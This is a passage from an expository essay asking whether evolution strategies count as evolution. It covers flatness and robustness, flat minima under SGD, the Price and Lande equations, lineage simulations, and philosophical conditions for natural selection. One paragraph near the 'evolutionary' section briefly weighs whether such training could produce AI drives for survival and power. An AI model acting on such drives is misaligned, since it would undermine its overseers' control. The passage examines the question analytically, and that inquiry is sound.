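The team then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once mutations were common enough. The fast programs were on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations did serious damage. The slow ones were on lower, flatter peaks, where mutated offspring still worked. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

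Other researchers later extended these experiments to phage, viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, neural networks that copied themselves with many errors evolved in the same direction, with lethal mutations becoming rarer and neutral or slightly harmful ones becoming more common.

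In theory, selection at high mutation rates favours the cloud of related genotypes with the highest average rate of replication, just as ES favours the cloud of networks with the highest average score. The crossover at σ ≈ 0.135 in the two-peak example also has a biological counterpart. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a mutation rate above which a population can stay on a lower, flatter peak but not on a higher, narrower one.

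The name "survival of the flattest" is slightly misleading, because it suggests an exception to survival of the fittest. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, like speed of replication, so the flattest genotype can be the fittest when the mutation rate is high enough. ES therefore resembles ordinary natural selection in favouring solutions that are robust to perturbation.

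The robust digital organisms won over many generations because their mutated offspring went on to reproduce. In ES, however, no copy has offspring, and the preference for robustness is already in the average that each update is meant to raise. Lehman and colleagues point out that in most evolutionary algorithms robustness is only an indirect result of selection. Individuals that control their own mutation rate can also become robust in a trivial way, by mutating less, but ES can't do this because σ is fixed.

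### Which function ES climbs

In both views, ES follows a gradient, and the only difference is which function it climbs. Lehman and colleagues say that a user who wants ES to behave more like finite differences or SGD can reduce σ.

Their case is strongest where the score jumps. Suppose a network with one weight, x, scores 0 when x is below 1 and 1 otherwise. At x = 0 the true slope is zero, so an exact gradient method would not move the weight. But with σ = 0.5, about 2% of the copies land above 1, and the smoothed objective has a slope of about 0.11 towards the step. Many scores used with language models jump in this way, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the smoothed objective as the one ES optimises, and notes that it is smooth even when the score is not. For such scores, describing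 ES as an estimate of the gradient at θ leaves out the smoothing, which gives ES a slope to follow.

For a smooth score and small σ, we can calculate how much the two functions differ. To second order, F(θ + σε) is F(θ), plus a slope term proportional to σ, plus a curvature term proportional to σ². The slope term averages zero, and only the squares of the noise entries survive in the curvature term, which leaves

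J(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · T(θ)

Here T is the sum of the second derivatives of F, one for each weight. It is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. T is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper one, so ES maximises the score minus a penalty for sharpness. For the narrow peak above, T is −10/0.1² = −1,000, and with σ = 0.02 the penalty is 0.2, which gives the smoothed height of 9.8. At σ = 0.5 the formula fails, because the noise reaches far beyond the top of the peak.

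Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, tested this penalty with a single mirrored pair per step. They minimised an error instead of maximising a score, so peaks became valleys, or minima. One of their test functions was (y·z − 1)²/2, where y and z are lists of 100 weights. Its error is zero whenever y·z is 1, but some of these solutions are much sharper than others. Gradient descent left the sharpness almost unchanged, while the mirrored-pair method with σ = 0.1 steadily reduced it. The effect disappeared when they let σ shrink towards zero, as expected from the formula. They also proved that the method approaches the flattest minimum, but only for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys.

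This penalty can arise without scoring a population. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that a method can add noise to the weights, compute the exact gradient at the noisy weights by backpropagation and apply it to the original weights. On average, this follows the gradient of the same smoothed function. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) finds that gradient descent with noise in the weights drifts towards flat regions. So a developer could give a gradient method the robustness that Lehman and colleagues found in ES.

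### Flat minima under SGD

Ordinary SGD may already favour robust weights to some extent. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that it tends to end in flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the error, and that networks in such minima do better on new data. SGD's steps are noisy because it computes each one from a random batch of examples, though it doesn't add noise to the weights themselves as ES does. If the noise in its steps pushes SGD out of sharp minima, SGD and ES differ less than the contrast between optimising one network and optimising an average over many suggests.

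Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained small networks on MNIST with SGD and, at different times, switched a copy to gradient descent on the whole training set. Without batch noise, the copy slid to the bottom of its current valley. Copies that switched later reached flatter valleys with lower test error, until SGD settled in one valley. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which make SGD noisier, delayed this settling and led to flatter minima. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise is stronger where the error surface curves more, so SGD escapes from sharp valleys more easily. But accuracy on new images varied little in this small task.

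Measuring flatness is also difficult. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured sharpness without changing any output. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a measure that corrects for the geometry of weight space and derives a preference for flat minima under that measure.

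Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, give the clearest evidence on the other side. They found an exact solution for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. There, SGD favours solutions where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are the flattest solutions only if the training labels are equally noisy in every output. If some outputs are much noisier than others, SGD can end up in an arbitrarily sharp minimum even though flatter ones exist. In experiments with several other kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in language models, solutions also became sharper as the noise became more uneven.

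The team suggests that language has this unevenness, because a word like "the" is easy to predict and most nouns are not. But their theory covers only small learning rates, and they say large ones might suppress the sharpening.

Gradient descent on the whole training set often makes the error surface sharper too, until the sharpness reaches 2 divided by the learning rate. The November 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* covers this result and still concludes that the noise of SGD typically favours flat regions, though uneven label noise can reverse the effect. The link between flatness and performance on new data is less certain. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites evidence that flatness depends heavily on settings such as the step size and doesn't always accompany better performance. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic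 (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, propose that flatness mainly reflects redundancy, a network having several ways to recognise the same feature.

SGD's tendency towards flat minima thus depends on the data, the batch size and the learning rate. For ES, the penalty on sharpness is part of the objective, and its strength depends on σ. ES can still reach a sharper solution than gradient descent. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the mirrored-pair method with gradient descent by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify sentences. They used the whole training set at every step to exclude batch noise. Both methods reduced the sharpness, but in most cases gradient descent reached a flatter solution and a lower training error. The team suspects that gradient descent's large learning rate was responsible.

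## The view that natural selection itself climbs a gradient

Some researchers argue that ES can be a gradient method, as the finite-difference and smoothing views both hold, and still be a form of evolution. Population genetics has long had equations in which natural selection moves the average traits of a population up a slope of fitness, so ES and evolution could both climb gradients. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) puts the point strongly: "Fitness gradients are what selection implicitly and automatically computes."

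### Selection as a covariance

The most general of these equations is the one George Price published in 1970. Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the trait value θᵢ, which could be a body height or a weight in a network. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so w averages 1. Offspring may also differ from their parents, by an average of Δθᵢ for type i. From one generation to the next, the mean trait then changes by

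Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Cov(w, θ) is the covariance of fitness and trait, the average of w times θ minus the product of the averages of w and θ. It is positive when individuals with larger trait values leave more offspring. E is an average over the parents. *Price's equation made clear* calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission covers every change that does not come from some types becoming more common than others. Random mutations add nothing to the second term if they raise the trait as often as they lower it.

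For example, suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and leaves one offspring each, while the other half has a value of 3 and leaves three. The average is two offspring, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. If offspring inherit their parents' values, the mean trait rises from 2 to 2.5. This increase equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, (0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3)/2 − 2 = 0.5.

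The covariance between the trait and relative fitness is also the variance of the trait times the slope of the line fitted to relative fitness against the trait. Here the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.5. Selection therefore changes the mean by the variance times the slope, which looks like a gradient step. The slope gives the direction and the variance acts as the learning rate, so without variation the mean doesn't change, however steep the slope.

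Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection follows when the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, so selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness. In the example, the average number of offspring rises from 2 to 2.5, a 25% increase that matches the variance of w, 0.25. *The Price Equation Program* splits the variance into a part predicted by an inherited gene and a part due to the environment, and only the inherited part carries over to the next generation. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* quotes a warning that this popular reading of Fisher's theorem is exact only under restricted conditions, though it is often a good approximation.

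In the 1970s Russell Lande wrote the same relationship for many traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of mean traits, and Δz̄ is its change over one generation. W̄ is mean fitness, and ∇ln W̄ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the mean traits. This gradient points in the direction in which a small shift of the means would raise mean fitness by the largest percentage. G is a matrix of heritable variation, whose diagonal entries give the variance of each trait and whose other entries show how strongly pairs of traits vary together. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* calls this equation the key theoretical tool for studying how traits evolve.

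G can turn the population away from the steepest path. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the gradient is 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The second trait changes by 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3. It rises even though selection favours lower values, because it is correlated with the first. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* gives such correlations as a reason traits sometimes evolve in the opposite direction to the one biologists predicted. ES avoids the problem by adding independent noise of the same size to every weight, so its G is σ² times the identity matrix and its average step follows the gradient.

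### From Lande's equation to the ES step

We can derive the ES update from selection alone, starting with an infinite asexual population whose traits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every trait. An individual's traits are then z = μ + σε, where ε is the same standard noise as in ES. Each individual leaves f(z) offspring, all exact copies of itself.

After one round, each z contributes to the new population in proportion to f(z), so the new mean is E[f(z)z]/E[f]. Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

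Δμ = E[f(z)(z − μ)]/E[f] = σ E[f(μ + σε) ε]/E[f]

The log-likelihood trick showed that ∇E[f] = (1/σ) E[f(μ + σε) ε]. Substituting this gives

Δμ = σ² ∇E[f]/E[f] = σ² ∇ln E[f]

This is Lande's equation with G = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. It is also the average ES step, α∇J, if the score is the number of offspring and the learning rate α is σ²/E[f]. The derivation does not assume that σ is small. A normally distributed population climbs a smoothed objective, which is the average fitness of its members. Grimmer makes the same connection in a footnote, observing that the population's spread smooths out fine ruggedness in the fitness landscape, and that the ES of Salimans and colleagues relies on the same smoothing.

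In the finite version, if the learning rate is σ² divided by the average score of the copies, the update moves θ to the average of the copies weighted by their scores. This is where the mean of the next generation would lie if each copy's number of offspring equaled its score.

The correspondence holds even though users of ES choose the learning rate freely. Adding the same positive constant to every score leaves ∇E[f] unchanged but raises E[f], which lowers the matching learning rate, σ²/E[f]. In biological terms, every copy receives some offspring regardless of merit, so selection is weaker. Any learning rate small enough that no copy ends up with a negative number of offspring therefore matches some strength of selection.

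### What happens to the variance

The match between selection and ES holds for a single step. Suppose fitness depends on one trait x as f(x) = exp(−(x − 3)²/2), a bell curve with its peak at 3, and the population starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. As a function of the population mean, average fitness is a wider bell curve with a variance of 1.25, so ∇ln E[f] is 3/1.25 = 2.4, and selection moves the mean by 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6. ES with the matching learning rate also moves its mean to 0.6.

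ES then draws fresh copies around 0.6 with a variance of 0.25, whereas selection has cut the natural population's variance to 0.2. The next step takes ES to 1.08 but the population only to 1.0. After ten rounds, ES has reached 2.68. Without new mutations, the population has reached 2.14 and is slowing down as its variation runs out.

Unlike natural selection, ES resets the variance at every step. In this example, mutation could have the same effect. If each birth added random changes with a variance of 0.05, the population's variance would return to 0.25 every generation, and the population would keep pace with ES exactly. A fixed amount of mutation works here because the logarithm of this fitness function has the same curvature everywhere. On an ordinary landscape, mutation would have to replace a different amount of variation in each place and each direction. A natural population can also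 lose its bell shape, for example by splitting between two peaks, while ES returns to a single round cloud at every step.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, work out the general rule. They treat fitness as a growth rate, which corresponds to the logarithm of the number of offspring used above. In their equations, selection moves the frequencies of types along the natural gradient, which Wierstra and colleagues also used. For a normally distributed population on a locally quadratic landscape, they show that one divided by the variance rises at a constant rate equal to the landscape's curvature. In the example the curvature is 1, so one divided by the variance runs 4, 5, 6 and so on.

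Selection reduces variance fastest in directions where fitness curves sharply, so the population takes small steps there and longer ones where fitness is closer to linear. After long selection, the population's total movement approaches one step of Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and reaches the top of a quadratic hill. In this respect, CMA-ES, which fits its sampling cloud to the landscape, is closer to natural selection than the OpenAI version, which uses a fixed round cloud.

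But selection also destroys the variation it needs. It creates no new types, and as it continues, a few successful ones dominate and give a poor estimate of the landscape. Otwinowski and LaMont found that selection of intermediate strength was the most informative. Their algorithm holds diversity constant, lets selection strengthen during the search, and recombines the whole population to make new variants. On 24 test functions with five variables, it performed about as well as CMA-ES. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, also notes that strong selection in nature uses up variation in the direction it favours, and mutation can take a while to restore it, whereas CMA-ES is designed to maintain enough variance to keep searching.

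### One mutation at a time

A population that contains no variation can still climb a gradient on average if mutations arrive one by one. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a single neural network. At each step, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights. It keeps the change if the error does not rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the rule is. This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles.

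For small σ, the weights on average follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Opposite mutations are equally likely, and if one lowers the error by a small amount δ, the other raises it by about δ. The program always keeps the first and rejects the second with a probability of about βδ, so the average movement is downhill and proportional to the slope. Each individual run behaves like gradient descent with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added at every step.

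When β is infinite, the program never accepts a worse network, which is also the rule of the 1964 strategy. Whitelam and colleagues show that its average movement per step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, directly down the gradient, regardless of how steep the slope is. In the limit of small mutations, even the oldest evolution strategy follows a gradient on average, without a population.

They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, which they trained to reproduce a sine curve. Averaging the weights from 100 separate runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. In a test on a smaller network with finite β, however, individual runs bore little resemblance to the gradient path, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. With larger mutations, the network may still learn, but no longer as gradient descent would, and with very large mutations it stops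 learning. The small-mutation result therefore can't explain why the Berlin students' random changes freed the jointed plate from a fold where a gradient-type strategy had stuck.

Grimmer accepts the mathematics but considers it useless to biologists, because the acceptance rule and its "temperature" come from statistical physics. An appendix by Otwinowski and LaMont largely answers this objection with a rule from population genetics. If mutations are rare, all individuals are identical when a new mutant appears, and its descendants either take over the population or die out. A harmful mutation never takes over. A helpful one has a small chance of doing so, proportional to its advantage, so a type with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of extinction. If mutations are normally distributed, the expected change is their covariance matrix times the gradient of fitness. This has the form of Lande's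 equation, with the variation in new mutations in place of the variation already in the population.

Kucharavy and colleagues start from a related model by the biologists John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr. It describes an organism that was well adapted until its environment changed, so that only a few of the available mutations improve it. They turn the model into a class of search algorithms that try random changes, score each one separately and keep the best. They prove that as the number of trials goes to infinity and the step length to zero, the chosen change converges to the SGD step. This happens because, on a smooth slope, the best step of a given short length is the one along the gradient.

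No computer can come close to this limit. With only 100 weights, a random direction has less than one chance in 10³¹ of lying within 30 degrees of the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues reply that the search needn't match the full gradient, because SGD's own steps point in different directions. In a network of about 10,000 weights, the steps from two batches of four images typically differed by about 80 degrees. So a random change only has to resemble one of the many steps SGD might have taken. With 20 trials per step, their search trained a network of 9,854 weights to more than 60% accuracy on MNIST in 800 steps, though this doesn't show that it followed the path SGD would have taken.

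Their proof does not cover ES, which they explicitly exclude because it combines the scores of many copies into one step. They argue that such mixing is unnecessary and probably harmful. Their evidence is that helpful mutations point in directions as unrelated as any two random vectors. But one would also expect this if each mutation were a very noisy estimate of the same gradient, and averaging is the standard way to reduce noise. Averaging also beat picking the best copy in experiments by Dailey and colleagues.

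### One formula for many algorithms

Frank offers the broadest unification. Starting from the Price equation, he writes the change made by any learning process as

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M stretches or shrinks the step in different directions. The bias b covers changes that the current slope does not cause, such as momentum, and ξ is zero-mean noise. For a population, M f is the selection term of the Price equation, rewritten as variance times slope. The bias comes from the transmission term, and Frank adds the noise separately. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope of the best-fitting line becomes an ordinary gradient.

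Many familiar methods then differ only in what they put into the formula. Lande's equation uses the covariance matrix of the traits for M. Gradient descent uses the learning rate, which is the same in every direction, and SGD adds noise through its choice of data. Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature. Adam scales the step for each weight using that weight's recent gradients, and adds momentum as a bias. Frank places OpenAI's ES in the same scheme, as a force times a metric.

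Grimmer calls this law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use it to classify the parts of an algorithm, but not to work out what kind of reproduction or mortality would produce the algorithm, or whether any could. For example, Frank includes the noise term to complete the formula rather than deriving it from how populations drift. When he derives the law, Frank himself describes it as a notational partition of change whose value lies in the connections it reveals.

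The charge matters for whether ES is evolution. Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses, also fits Frank's scheme, but few people would call it natural selection in the biological sense. *Price's equation made clear* warns against inferring selection from a covariance, even though every kind of selection can be written as one.

### SGD as a simulated lineage

Grimmer's stricter test is whether an algorithm computes what a real population would do, including its random drift. He starts from an infinite asexual population in which fitness depends only on an individual's genes and each birth adds Gaussian mutations with variance m². The population as a whole evolves deterministically, but its distribution can take complicated shapes, so Grimmer divides it into small, normally distributed groups and follows one of them. Each generation has three stages.

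1. Selection moves the group's mean by V∇ln f, where V is the group's variance and f is fitness. The variance is the learning rate.
2. Mutation raises the variance from V to V + m².
3. The simulation picks a narrower group at random from within this one and follows it from then on. If this lowers the variance by W, it also moves the mean by a random amount with variance W.

The random movement in the last stage is genetic drift, and the bookkeeping fixes its size:

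W = m² − (V_next − V)

SGD with this noise added faithfully simulates one lineage. It minimises the negative logarithm of fitness, and each new batch of data represents a change in the environment between generations. At a constant learning rate, the noise has variance m². If the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.009 and m² is 0.001, the noise variance must be 0.002 for that step. The learning rate cannot rise by more than m² per step, because mutation is the only source of new variation. Grimmer proves that many such lineages, weighted by their accumulated fitness, together reproduce the evolution of the whole population.

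The formula is an approximation for groups so small that the landscape hardly curves across them. A fuller version includes the variance that selection removes. In the bell-curve example above, where mutations of variance 0.05 exactly replace this variance, the required drift is zero.

Other methods pass, including approximations to Newton's method and natural gradient descent, if they receive the right noise and set their metric independently of the current gradient. Adam fails even with noise. It scales its step using the current gradient, which Grimmer corrects by using only earlier gradients. The more serious fault is momentum, which keeps the weights moving when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population can't adapt in a direction where there is no selection. In Grimmer's modified Adam, past progress only adds variance in the direction of earlier steps, so the population responds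 more strongly if selection still favours that direction. Both versions of Adam solved a standard test problem, a narrow curving ridge in two dimensions, but Grimmer did not try the modified version on a neural network.

OpenAI's 2017 ES program passed its updates to Adam, so by Grimmer's standard it contained a step that no evolving population could take. It also lacked the random drift that a finite population shows even when all its members are equally fit. When all copies in a set of mirrored pairs score the same, their contributions cancel and θ doesn't move. Grimmer leaves it to later work to fit CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies into the scheme.

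The equivalence is also less concrete than the word "simulation" suggests. An SGD program stores one network and computes how the mean of a group would move, without creating the group's members. The individuals that live and die exist only in the interpretation, and Grimmer describes the paper's contribution as interpretive.

### Sex, bell curves and moving landscapes

Grimmer's proof depends on asexual reproduction. If lineages can interbreed, following them separately no longer gives the right answer, because genes pass between them and recombination breaks up combinations that worked well together. The climbing doesn't depend on asexual reproduction. As *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes, biologists apply Lande's equation to infinite sexual populations in which very many genes affect each trait. G then contains only the additive genetic variation, the part in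 which the effects of separate genes add up.

Assuming a normal distribution is a further idealisation. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the breeder's equation, the one-trait relative of Lande's, relies strongly on a normal distribution of parental genotypes, which nobody can observe. He derives an exact alternative that works for any distribution of genotypes but requires the fitness function to be a bell curve. In ES the distribution is normal by construction, so Lande's equation describes an ES step more exactly than it describes the evolution of any animal.

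A more damaging objection is that natural selection often has no fixed fitness function to climb, since an organism's fitness can depend on what the others are like. Suppose a plant species has a tall variety that shades its neighbours, and let p be the fraction of plants that are tall. A tall plant leaves 4 − 2p seeds and a short one leaves 3 − 2p. The tall variety always leaves one more seed, so it spreads until it has replaced the short one. But the average number of seeds per plant is 3 − p, so selection steadily lowers the average from 3 to 2 as the tall variety spreads.

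Sewall Wright recognised this possibility early on, according to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*. The paper splits the slope of mean fitness into the difference in fitness between the two types and the average effect on everyone's fitness as one type becomes more common. Selection responds only to the difference. In the plant example, the difference is 1 and the average effect is −2, so mean fitness changes at a rate of −1 as p rises.

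Grimmer, and Otwinowski and LaMont, avoid this problem by assuming that fitness depends only on the individual. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) drops this assumption and proves a modified version of Fisher's theorem in which fitness can be any continuous function of all the populations present. But his theorem relates the variance in fitness to how fast the mix of types changes, and does not imply that mean fitness improves.

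ES usually avoids the difficulty, because a copy's score in a game or on a set of questions depends only on its own weights and luck. Replacing scores with ranks makes each copy's influence depend on the rest of its group, but the order still comes from a fixed scoring rule. If a developer scored the copies by making them compete with one another, there would be no fixed landscape, and the same would be true of a policy gradient method trained that way. Evolution therefore climbs a gradient in some natural populations but not in others, and ordinary ES resembles the populations in which it does.

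### What the word "evolutionary" then covers

On this view, the OpenAI blog post was wrong to contrast black-box optimisation with biological evolution, since one procedure can be both. But by the same reasoning, SGD also counts as evolution. With a specific kind of noise, SGD simulates an asexual lineage, and in some respects it passes Grimmer's test more easily than OpenAI's ES does. Replacing SGD with ES would therefore not introduce evolution into a process that lacked it.

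If the match between the ES update and Lande's equation were a reason to fear that ES would produce drives for survival and power, as evolution did in us, it would therefore be an equal reason to fear gradient training. A reason to fear ES in particular would have to rest on something these equations leave out, and they leave out a great deal. Lande's equation tracks only the mean of a population, so it can describe organisms that inherit traits, compete and die, but also a program that draws random numbers and averages them.

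## The view that evolution strategies lack what makes selection Darwinian

Lande's equation describes how the average of a population moves. On a stricter view, natural selection is only one way the average can move, and it requires that individuals differ, that some have more offspring than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. No perturbed copy in ES has offspring of its own, so on this view ES follows the same equation as evolution through a different process.

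### What natural selection requires

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith has examined the short definitions that biologists use. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, takes as his standard example three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: members of a species differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Heredity: the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
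3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation must cause the differences in reproduction. If tall individuals have more offspring by luck, the average height rises through drift rather than selection. He also excludes culling alone. Suppose a disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A, and nobody reproduces. The mix of types has changed, but he doesn't count this as evolution by natural selection until it affects reproduction, though he grants that the boundary is unclear.

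His list leaves out some features that people associate with evolution. Variation doesn't have to be random. Offspring don't have to be faithful copies, as long as parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. He also sees no theoretical divide within biology between natural selection and artificial selection by a breeder.

Two years later, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded one. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and he places such populations on several scales: the fidelity of heredity (H), the amount of variation, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, the strength of competition over reproduction, and the extent to which reproductive success depends on an individual's own properties instead of its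 circumstances. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, and the rest are more or less marginal.

Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discussed the book in a symposium of the same title. Sterelny gave the cells of a worker ant as an example of a minimal case. The cells divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, and some mutations affect how fast a cell divides, but the population can't evolve very far. Dennett welcomed the scales because they make definitions less important. He cares less about whether viruses are alive than about which Darwinian features they share with bacteria and with us.

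### Looking for the parents

ES easily meets the requirement of variation, since every copy has different weights and its score depends on those weights and some luck in the game. The noise is also random with respect to which direction is better. Grimmer requires this of a faithful simulation, but Godfrey-Smith does not.

The trouble starts with reproduction because, as Godfrey-Smith points out in his book, we can't talk about heritability or fitness without knowing which individual is the parent of which. There are two ways to identify parents in ES, and neither satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions.

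If we call θ the parent and the copies its offspring, the copies vary and earn different scores, but the program deletes all of them, so none leaves more offspring than another. Even culling leaves survivors. By this standard the copies in ES are less Darwinian than the cells of a worker ant, which at least divide. Selection doesn't act on θ either. Each θ is replaced by a new one, but only one exists at a time, so it has no rivals.

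Alternatively, all the copies could be seen as joint parents of the next θ, and through it of every copy in the next step. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term "pseudo-offspring", consider this reading and note that natural evolution doesn't "mate" hundreds or thousands of individuals at once. The main problem, though, is that every copy would have exactly the same offspring. The number of parents matters less, since two parents are normal and biology might have had species with five.

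In the earlier example of the Price equation, half of the parents had a trait value of 1 and half had a value of 3. After one generation, a quarter of the population has the value 1 and three quarters have the value 3, so the mean is 2.5. ES with the matching learning rate also arrives at 2.5, but as a single point where no individual had been, and it then scatters new copies around that point. The point is a weighted average of the old copies, with a weight of three quarters on the copy at 3 and one quarter on the copy at 1. Every new copy starts from this same average, so no parent passes its trait on to a line of its own.

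We can't use the Price equation to decide which reading is right, because its terms depend on how we count offspring. If we credit each copy with a share of the next θ in proportion to its score, as we do to match Lande's equation, the selection term accounts for the whole movement of the mean. If we instead count individual offspring, every copy has the same number, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole movement.

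The philosopher Samir Okasha has proposed a different measure of selection, the covariance between an individual's fitness and the average trait of its offspring. In ES this covariance is zero under either way of counting, because the average is the same for every copy. This shows that the match between ES and selection depends on dividing up the parentage of a single point. The result isn't decisive, because Godfrey-Smith doesn't think Okasha's measure is better than the usual one.

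### Low scorers, outside scores and competition

A bad copy in ES influences how θ changes, whereas a dead organism has no further influence on its species' traits. Subtracting the mean score, or converting the scores to ranks between −½ and ½, gives the copies in the lower half negative weights, so θ moves away from them. Zhang and colleagues trace this to natural evolution strategies, which were designed to use information from all the offspring, including those that did poorly.

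This is partly a matter of how the update is written, although it looks like the least biological part of the algorithm. As the match with Lande's equation showed, a small enough learning rate makes the update equivalent to weak selection, in which even the worst copy leaves some offspring. For mirrored pairs, ranks between −½ and ½ and the plain update rule, this equivalence holds for learning rates up to 2σ², which is 0.0008 for σ = 0.02.

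With a higher learning rate, some copies would need a negative number of offspring, which is impossible. The closest case in Godfrey-Smith's paper is inheritance in which offspring are systematically unlike their parents. Such a population would still respond to selection, but he notes that it looks anti-Darwinian to anyone who cares about how adaptations accumulate, and his own definition assumes that offspring resemble their parents.

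A common objection to calling ES evolution is that the user sets the score, whereas in nature fitness is just success in surviving and reproducing. Godfrey-Smith's paper gives little support to this objection. A cattle breeder also chooses which animals have calves, and the herd still evolves by selection. Selection can take place whatever the source of the score, though the source may affect which traits spread.

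Competition is a stronger candidate for what ES lacks. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that undergo paradigmatic natural selection. The copies in ES play separate games and cannot take points, memory or processor time from each other. Ranking their scores introduces a weak substitute for competition, because one copy can rise only if another falls. Raw scores don't have this effect. However, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't include scarcity, so a lack of competition makes a population a less typical case of natural selection but doesn't disqualify it.

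### Algorithms in which the copies do reproduce

Several other algorithms show what ES would look like with parents. The clearest example is the genetic algorithm (GA) in *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), which Uber AI Labs tested alongside the other ES studies. The GA starts with 1,000 randomly weighted networks and repeats four steps.

1. Each network plays a full game, and its score is its fitness.
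2. The highest scorers become parents and the program drops the rest. This is called truncation selection.
3. The program makes 999 offspring. For each one it picks a parent at random, copies it and adds Gaussian noise to all the weights.
4. The best network of the old generation joins them unchanged. To avoid choosing one that was merely lucky, the program first has the top ten play 30 more games each.

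Many genetic algorithms also mix the weights of several parents, but Such and colleagues left this out for simplicity. Every network therefore has exactly one parent, and its ancestry goes back to one of the original random networks.

The program used these ancestries to store each network of four million weights as a list of random seeds, one for the first ancestor and one for each later mutation. The list is enough to rebuild the network and took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than the weights. Machines running ES also exchange seeds, but each of those seeds identifies the noise in a copy that is about to be discarded.

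Tierra and Avida, two platforms for studying artificial life, run self-copying programs like those in the "survival of the flattest" experiments. According to Grimmer, the platforms evaluate fitness only implicitly, as the programs compete for shared computing resources, whereas his own framework needs a fitness function written by the user. On these platforms, a program that copies itself faster leaves more copies without needing an explicit score.

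| | OpenAI's ES | Older strategies that keep the best offspring | GA of Such and colleagues | Tierra and Avida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next round | A single point, θ | The best offspring, as parents | The best networks, as parents, and the top one unchanged | The programs that have survived or copied themselves |
| Effect of a low score | θ moves away from the copy | No offspring | No offspring | No score; poor copiers leave fewer copies |
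| Do offspring take after particular parents? | No | Yes, unless the program merges all the parents | Yes | Yes |
| What decides success | The user's scoring rule | The user's scoring rule | The user's scoring rule | Competition for computing resources |
| What does the copying | The training program | The training program | The training program | The organism's own code |

The networks in the GA depend on outside machinery to reproduce, as viruses depend on the cells they infect. Godfrey-Smith calls this scaffolded reproduction and treats it as less than paradigmatic. In the symposium, the biologist David Queller objected that this dependence makes little difference. A cowbird lays its eggs in other birds' nests and relies on those birds to raise its young, but nobody considers it less Darwinian than a falcon. On either view, the GA's networks reproduce.

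### Whether the distinction affects performance

Zhang and colleagues suggest that what ES does and how it does it probably matter more for machine learning than whether it is "truly evolution in the spirit of nature". Two sets of experiments from the time are relevant to this question.

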